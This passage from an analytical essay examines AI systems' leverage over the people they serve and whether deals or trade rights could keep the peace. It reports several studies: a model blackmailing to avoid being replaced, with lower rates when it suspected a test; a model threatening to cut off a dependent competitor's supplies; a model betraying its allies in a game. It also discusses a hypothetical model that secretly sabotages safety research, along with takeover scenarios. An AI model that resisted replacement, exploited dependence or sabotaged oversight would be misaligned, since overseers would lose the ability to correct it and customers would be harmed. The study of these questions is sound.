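The details fit the theory less well. Many models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement would pursue the same goal. In a similar test Anthropic reported a month earlier, Claude Opus 4 did so in 84% of runs even though the emails said its successor shared its values. A system pursuing only its goal should have had no reason to resist such a replacement. The model may have been trying to preserve itself, or it may have been following the story the emails seemed to call for. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately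 left it few other ways to avoid being replaced, and discovering an affair hours before a shutdown resembles a fictional plot.

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. The runs weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the belief may not have caused the difference. Still, a model's good conduct in an obvious test may not carry over to real use.

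Newer models do much better. Anthropic says that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test. But the test is famous, which makes the result less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a month earlier, often remarked that it seemed to be under evaluation, and its behavior got somewhat worse when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion. They also found that training a model on scenarios very similar to the test reduces blackmail there but doesn't improve its behavior much elsewhere. Teaching models the reasons for behaving well worked better, but a score of zero on the original test doesn't show which kind of training a model had.

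### Trading with a rival in need

Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run businesses, has studied a situation closer to ordinary hold-up. In one of its simulations, several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a year. They buy from wholesalers, set their own prices, and can email and trade with one another. Each model is instructed to do whatever it takes to end the year with as much money as possible.

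In February 2026, Andon Labs described a game in which Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a rival run by GPT-5.2 was short of stock and sold it chocolate bars at markups of more than 70%. This resembles a tug captain naming a high price for a rescue in a storm. The rival needed stock urgently, but it hadn't come to depend on Opus 4.6 and could order from a wholesaler if it was willing to wait.

A case from two months later fits the definition of hold-up. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Andon Labs found that an early version of the model had turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. The model then threatened to cut off the competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. Opus 4.6 had not done anything similar.

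The model provided good service first and made its demand once the customer depended on it, as the theory of growing leverage predicts. But a seller that noticed its advantage only after the customer had come to rely on it would have acted the same way. The model had also been told to make as much money as it could, so its demand, however ruthless, served that goal. A company that gives a model this instruction could end up holding up its customers without anyone having decided to.

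John Nash and three other game theorists devised the four-player board game So Long Sucker in 1950. Players need allies to survive but can't win without eventually betraying them. In January 2026, four models played 162 games of it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to keep an ally's chips safe in what it called an "alliance bank", and later announced that the bank had closed. Gemini thus made its partners dependent before exploiting them. When four copies of Gemini played one another, none of them proposed a bank and they took turns instead.

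Gemini won 90% of the long games but only 9% of the short ones, which ended before an alliance could become useful. A short test would have ranked it among the weakest players. But its opponents weren't strong, and Kimi K2 sometimes seems to have lost track of who held which chips. Because the rules reward betrayal, the games are better evidence of how well a model can exploit trust than of whether it would do so when honesty was an option.

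### A test in which leverage grows

The models in most of these experiments were playing for points or imaginary money, which they had no clear reason to want. The prisoner's dilemma is also one of the most discussed games, so a model may be repeating advice from its training data. A model usually starts each new game with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't build the long relationship that restrains a human supplier. Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in these experiments.

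The wording of a prompt can affect a model's behavior more than the incentives do. In a bluffing game from Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit, GPT-4o Mini bluffed 8% of the time when the prompt told a story about claims and challenges, but about 66% of the time when it described the same rules more drily. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time with either prompt.

None of these experiments was designed so that a model could see its leverage growing toward a peak. One that did so could be fairly simple. Suppose a model supplies a customer and earns 10 points for each round of honest dealing. There is a 90% chance of another round, and a hold-up brings in a larger sum but ends the relationship. The researchers could then compare four versions:

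| What a hold-up brings in | Extra chance of replacement each round | A model that only wants points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in every round | None | Never holds the customer up |
| 150 in every round | None | Does so in round one |
| 150 for nine rounds, then 500 in round ten | None | Waits until round ten |
| 150 for nine rounds, then 500 in round ten | 20% | Does so in round one |

In the third version, waiting for round ten is worth about 255 points at the start, so the model turns down the 150 points. In the fourth, the risk of replacement reduces the value of waiting to about 60, so the model takes the 150 immediately. A fully committed model would deal honestly in all four versions. The researchers would also need to try larger sums, in case its commitment has a limit.

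A model that never noticed the larger gain would also look honest. The researchers could check for this by asking another copy of the model how a supplier could earn the most. They would need to vary the wording, hide the game inside a longer task so that it looked less like a test, and repeat the experiment with each new model. The customer should also have something to lose, because a model may treat taking points from a nameless opponent very differently from withholding medicines that a hospital needs.

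## Could repeated trade or advance deals remove the reason to make the demand?

People could make honest dealing worth more to an AI system by letting it trade on its own account. They could also buy a system's help in advance, while it is still too weak to demand much.

### Many small trades in place of one conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in detail that AI systems should be able to trade with people, and would give them some of the legal rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. At present an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can delete it, retrain it or take whatever it earns, so a system with its own aims gains little by staying peaceful.

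They model the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma between people and AI systems, with each side acting as a single player. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, meaning try to disempower it permanently. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

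A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. A system might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both do better to keep trading.

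They think a simpler right, such as a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, would be too fragile, though it could keep the peace with the payoffs above. People would still make the system work mostly for them, keeping 3,500 and giving it 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. This would no longer work if an attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. After giving the system the 1,000 it needs, people would have 2,999, so they would do better to leave it alone and get 3,000. But the system would then do best to attack. Trade avoids this problem because it creates something new to share.

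### How many trades would be enough?

The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more trades, but that is true only if both sides are patient enough. In the basic condition for a supplier, π is now 3 and G is 5,000, so trade is worth more than an attack only if

5,000 ≤ 3/(1 − δ).

This requires a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.9994 from one trade to the next. At a δ of 0.999, even trading forever is worth only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 needed.

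A δ of 0.9994 per trade isn't extreme if trades are frequent. It is equivalent to an annual δ of about 0.80 with one trade a day, or about 0.97 with one a week. A system with an annual δ of 0.9 would need about 176 trades a year to reach 0.9994 per trade. A perceived 50% chance each year that its developer would replace it would raise that to about 1,330. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so discounting needn't defeat their argument. The argument depends on how much a year's trade is worth compared with a successful attack, which nobody knows. They describe their numbers as schematic.

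A known end to trade is harder to deal with. According to another of their footnotes, cooperation emerges only if the number of trades isn't fixed in advance. Suppose both sides know that trade will stop after 10,000 rounds. Once 1,666 rounds remain, the rest of the trade is worth 4,998, so each side would rather attack. Each then wants to strike first, and backward induction moves the attack to the first round. The same could happen if both sides could foresee the date when people would have nothing left to sell. If they knew only that this might happen in any year, the risk would just lower δ.

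Even when the game has no known end, mutual attack remains an equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's final version, as they acknowledge. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. Suppose each side chooses once between attacking now and trading for good, and the present value of all future trade to each side is V. Trading is better only if the chance that the other side stays peaceful is at least 1,000/(V − 4,000).

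| Value of all future trade to each side | Chance of peace at which trading breaks even |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 6% |

So 1,667 trades are enough only if each side is almost certain that the other won't attack. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than that. They also suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak enough for people to exploit, because giving up that advantage would show that people mean to cooperate. That may reassure the AI systems, but it gives people no evidence about whether the AI systems will cooperate.

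### What if there is more to take each year?

The model keeps the value of an attack at 5,000 however powerful the system becomes. Suppose instead that this value grows by 10% a year, while trade brings the system 600 a year and its δ is 0.9, so future trade is worth 6,000. An attack becomes worth more than future trade in the second year, but by the waiting rule the system still gains more from another year of trade and growth. It would trade for about 27 years, if the growth lasted that long, and then attack. If the gains from trade also grew by 10% a year, the system would never gain by attacking. The proposal therefore depends on trade becoming more valuable at least as fast as the system becomes more dangerous.

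Trade can raise the value of an attack because it makes people richer. Suppose people save the 3 they earn from each trade and an attacker could seize half of their savings. Each trade then adds 1.5 to the value of an attack, and that value passes 6,000 after 667 trades. The real number of trades would be higher, since a conflict would destroy some of this wealth.

The model also leaves out hold-up, because its AI systems can trade or attack but can't threaten to stop trading unless they get better terms. Courts enforce existing contracts but don't usually force a supplier to agree to a new one. A hospital's scheduling system could therefore honor every contract and then refuse to renew except at a ruinous price. With property rights, it might also buy the computers it runs on or the only competing system, which would make its demand hard to refuse. Competition law and price controls could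 prevent some of this, and the hospital could divide its business among several systems. But people are likely to depend more on AI systems as they trade more with them.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade tends to accompany peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traditionally traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on international trade found about twice as many studies linking it to peace as to conflict. But half a century of gas sales did not stop Russia from cutting off its European customers. And in all these cases, both sides were people who still had something to fear from each other.

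### Would people still have anything to sell?

Trade can't keep the peace if people have nothing the AI system wants. Salib and Goldstein reply that, because of comparative advantage, a worker can be worth hiring even if the employer is better at the job. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty is an accountant who would prepare Alice's tax return for $300. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, faster than Betty, but that would cost her $500 in fees, so she comes out $200 ahead by hiring Betty. An AI system better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers, so that it could use its own chips for something more valuable.

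The answer depends on what the system is short of. If it is short of chips, people are useful because they don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it does better to take the energy for itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in that case.

Comparative advantage also shows only that Alice gains from Betty's work, not how much. At a δ of 0.9, saving $200 a year is worth $2,000 to her. If she could seize Betty's $100,000 office without risk, the savings on tax returns wouldn't stop her. Similarly, trade would restrain the AI system only if people's work were worth more to it than their land, energy and computers, minus the cost of taking them.

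That loss could be large. Salib and Goldstein imagine that people and an AI system have even chances of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would gain from a peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%. They suggest that people could keep the losses from war high with an imperfect off switch, or with a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI system seized power. But if the system's chance of winning rose to 90%, its expected share from fighting would be 72% and people's would be 8%. A peaceful split would still be possible, but only if it gave the system at least 72%.

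### What if the rights make the system stronger?

Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for systems of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which could still lose a conflict. People don't need to bargain with weaker systems, and stronger ones don't need to bargain with people. But a system of moderate power might use its new income to grow strong enough that it no longer needs trade, and then attack.

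They reply that without the rights, conflict would almost certainly come sooner, so at worst the rights delay it. That is persuasive only if people and the system would otherwise soon fight. If people could have controlled the system for several more years, or switched it off safely, granting it rights might leave them worse off.

They would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and could require them to let regulators inspect their work. Penalties would depend on how far an offense helped the system escape control, even if the offense had done no harm yet. A system that owns property has something to lose, whereas one that already expects deletion has little more to fear. But a fine won't work on a system that can refuse to pay, so these rules would have to stop it from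 growing that strong.

### Buying help from a weaker system

An early deal has the more modest aim of paying a weak misaligned system to help protect people from a stronger one. Redwood Research illustrates this with an imaginary company in 2028. In March, its model CoCo-Q is secretly misaligned but has no realistic chance of seizing power. It does most of its work properly and occasionally sabotages safety research. The company never finds out. In December it deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, and this eventually leads to a takeover.

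The company might have prevented this by making CoCo-Q an offer. CoCo-Q would stop its sabotage, report any security flaws it knew about and demonstrate how it could deceive the company. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees would spend it on CoCo-Q's aims, provided the spending did no harm. The foundation could pay out part of the money once the company had checked some of CoCo-Q's help, but would hold most of it in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal. The trustees could also sign contracts for CoCo-Q, which can't legally sign them itself.

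Suppose that without a deal, people have a 70% chance of keeping control of the future, a later AI system has a 29.5% chance of taking it, and an early system has a 0.5% chance. With the early system's help, people's chance would rise to 85%, but the early system would give up its own. People offer it 2% of all future resources if they stay in control. If it estimates a 50% chance that they will keep the promise, the offer is worth 0.85 × 2% × 0.5 = 0.85% of the future, more than the 0.5% it would have without a deal. People's expected share rises from 70% to about 83%, even if they hand over the full 2%.

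The less the system trusts people to pay, the more they have to offer. If it thinks the chance of payment is only 20%, they must offer about 3%. People benefit from the deal as long as they offer less than 17.6%, so a deal is possible if the system thinks the chance of payment is at least 3.3%. Now suppose the early system had a 10% chance of taking control and the later one had 20%. The early system would be giving up much more, so it would have to think the chance of payment was at least 67%. A deal is therefore easiest to make well before the system's leverage peaks.

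The company making the offer may not be able to deliver it. No company can promise 2% of the future, although it can promise a few million dollars, which may be enough for a system with modest aims. The company might also refuse to finance the system's aims because it finds them abhorrent. And if AI improves very quickly, a company may have only a few weeks between when it can control its models without a deal and when no deal it could deliver would satisfy them.

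### Whose promise is it?

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains that it is unclear whether a deal made with a model in one conversation would bind it in others. A company's staff can look up the terms of a contract later, but a model may be having thousands of conversations at once without being able to remember one in another. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts or, probably better, training the model on documents about it. Even then, a model might agree to a deal it can't keep, or agree to stop sabotage it wasn't committing.

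People can avoid some of this uncertainty by making deals only for things they can check, such as a security flaw that a model reveals and the company's engineers can test. A promise never to seize power is harder to check, because people may find out that the model was lying only when they can no longer do anything about it.

Paying for confessions could encourage models to scheme. Transformer gives the example of a company that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed. A model could respond by scheming and saving the evidence to sell. The company could pay only for scheming that happened before the offer, but later models might expect another offer. Salib doubts that confessing would be a good bargain for the model anyway, because its developers may respond by altering it or refusing to deploy it. The payment would have to make up for that loss.

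### Why people's own record matters

In these early deals, the AI system usually delivers first, which lets people hold it up. Once CoCo-Q has revealed its sabotage, it has no leverage left. The company can keep the evidence, retrain the model and give nothing in return. The company also has a transcript of the negotiation, which CoCo-Q may not remember.

Developers also often test models by putting them in invented situations, so a model that receives a generous offer has good reason to suspect another test. Transformer describes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton for formal honesty policies. Developers would attach a special tag only to genuine situations, including real offers, and would compensate models they had deceived in safety tests. The tag would be useful only if developers never attached it to a false offer, even when a tagged false offer might expose a dangerous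 model.

In one experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do. Some versions included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered a deal, Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated the money. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to take its objection to Fish, who works on model welfare. The experiment is weak evidence that money motivates models, but it adds to people's record of paying what they promised. Later models may read about it in their training data.

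A company can build such a record cheaply by making small deals and paying immediately. But this record has the same weakness as a supplier's record of small orders, because paying $4,000 doesn't show that the company would pay $400 million to a model it had already retired. Handing the larger sum to independent trustees in advance would be more convincing.

The two sides could also negotiate through AI delegates in a sealed environment that revealed only the final agreement. If the talks failed, the company would not learn what the system had admitted, so the system would risk less by taking part. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this.

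### A promise from a system beyond punishment

A deal is much harder to make when people must perform first. Suppose they let a weak AI system grow into one far more capable than any person, and it promises them a large share of the universe's resources in return. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book website, If Anyone Builds It, argues against such a deal. Once the system is powerful, people can't punish it for breaking its word and have nothing more to offer, so it gains nothing by keeping the promise.

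The system might still keep its word out of something like honor. The argument is that human honor evolved because people who kept their promises gained a useful reputation, and a dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an ability to work out when cheating was safe. Training an AI system is a very different process, so it may not produce the same feeling. Even with a sense of honor, people often break promises to those who have become too weak to object, as European colonists broke many of their treaties with Native Americans. That history is equally a reason for an AI system to doubt people's promises.

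Even if the system could bind itself, people couldn't tell whether it had. *If Anyone Builds It* compares them to a buyer who can't judge used cars. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should therefore pay only if there is at least an 80% chance that the car works. But a dishonest dealer who realizes the buyer can't judge cars will bring out a broken one. An AI system could offer people tools for checking its intentions, but they would have to trust the tools.

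A weak system might also be sincere but wrong about what it would do later. Few adults feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. This is a strong objection to letting a system become powerful in return for a promise, but it doesn't rule out deals with systems that are still weak. If Anyone Builds It accepts that weaker systems may keep their word.

### Programs that can read each other

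Two AI systems might be able to trust each other without the threat of later punishment. If Anyone Builds It describes a program called FairBot, which plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading the other player's code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects, so a program that always defects can't exploit it.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other's decision before it can make its own. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. Under this theorem, if a system of logic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of this, each would find that the other was going to cooperate, and so would cooperate too. This meets the theorem's condition, so the proof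 exists and both cooperate, even if their code is written in different programming languages.

People can't make such a deal with an AI system, because they can't read its code well enough to prove what it will do, and it can't read their minds that way either. People wouldn't need proof if they could reliably predict which systems would keep their word once they became powerful. They could then release only those systems, which would give a system that wanted to be released a reason to become trustworthy in this way. Until people can make such predictions, two advanced AI systems may find it easier to make binding deals with each other than with people.

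### Settling up before the peak

Deals that both sides complete while the system is weak largely avoid the promise-keeping objection. A model can report a security flaw, the company can test it, and the foundation can make a donation the same day. Most of the small trades that Salib and Goldstein describe are just as safe individually. But the peace they describe depends on future trades being worth more to the system than whatever it could take when its leverage peaks.

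Escrow can work for a system like CoCo-Q, which will never be strong enough to seize the fund. CoCo-Q has to trust people to pay later, and it has a reason to want them to stay in control, since they can't pay otherwise. Escrow may not work for CoCo-R, which might take the money.

Paying a system now for good behavior later doesn't work, because once the system has the money, the payment no longer gives it a reason to behave well. Payment in computing power may even help the system reach its peak sooner. A donation to charity at least carries less of that risk.

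People can still use what they learn from early deals to limit a later system's leverage. For example, an earlier model's confession might persuade the hospital to keep several independent systems ready, so that any one of them would gain less from a hold-up than from ordinary use.
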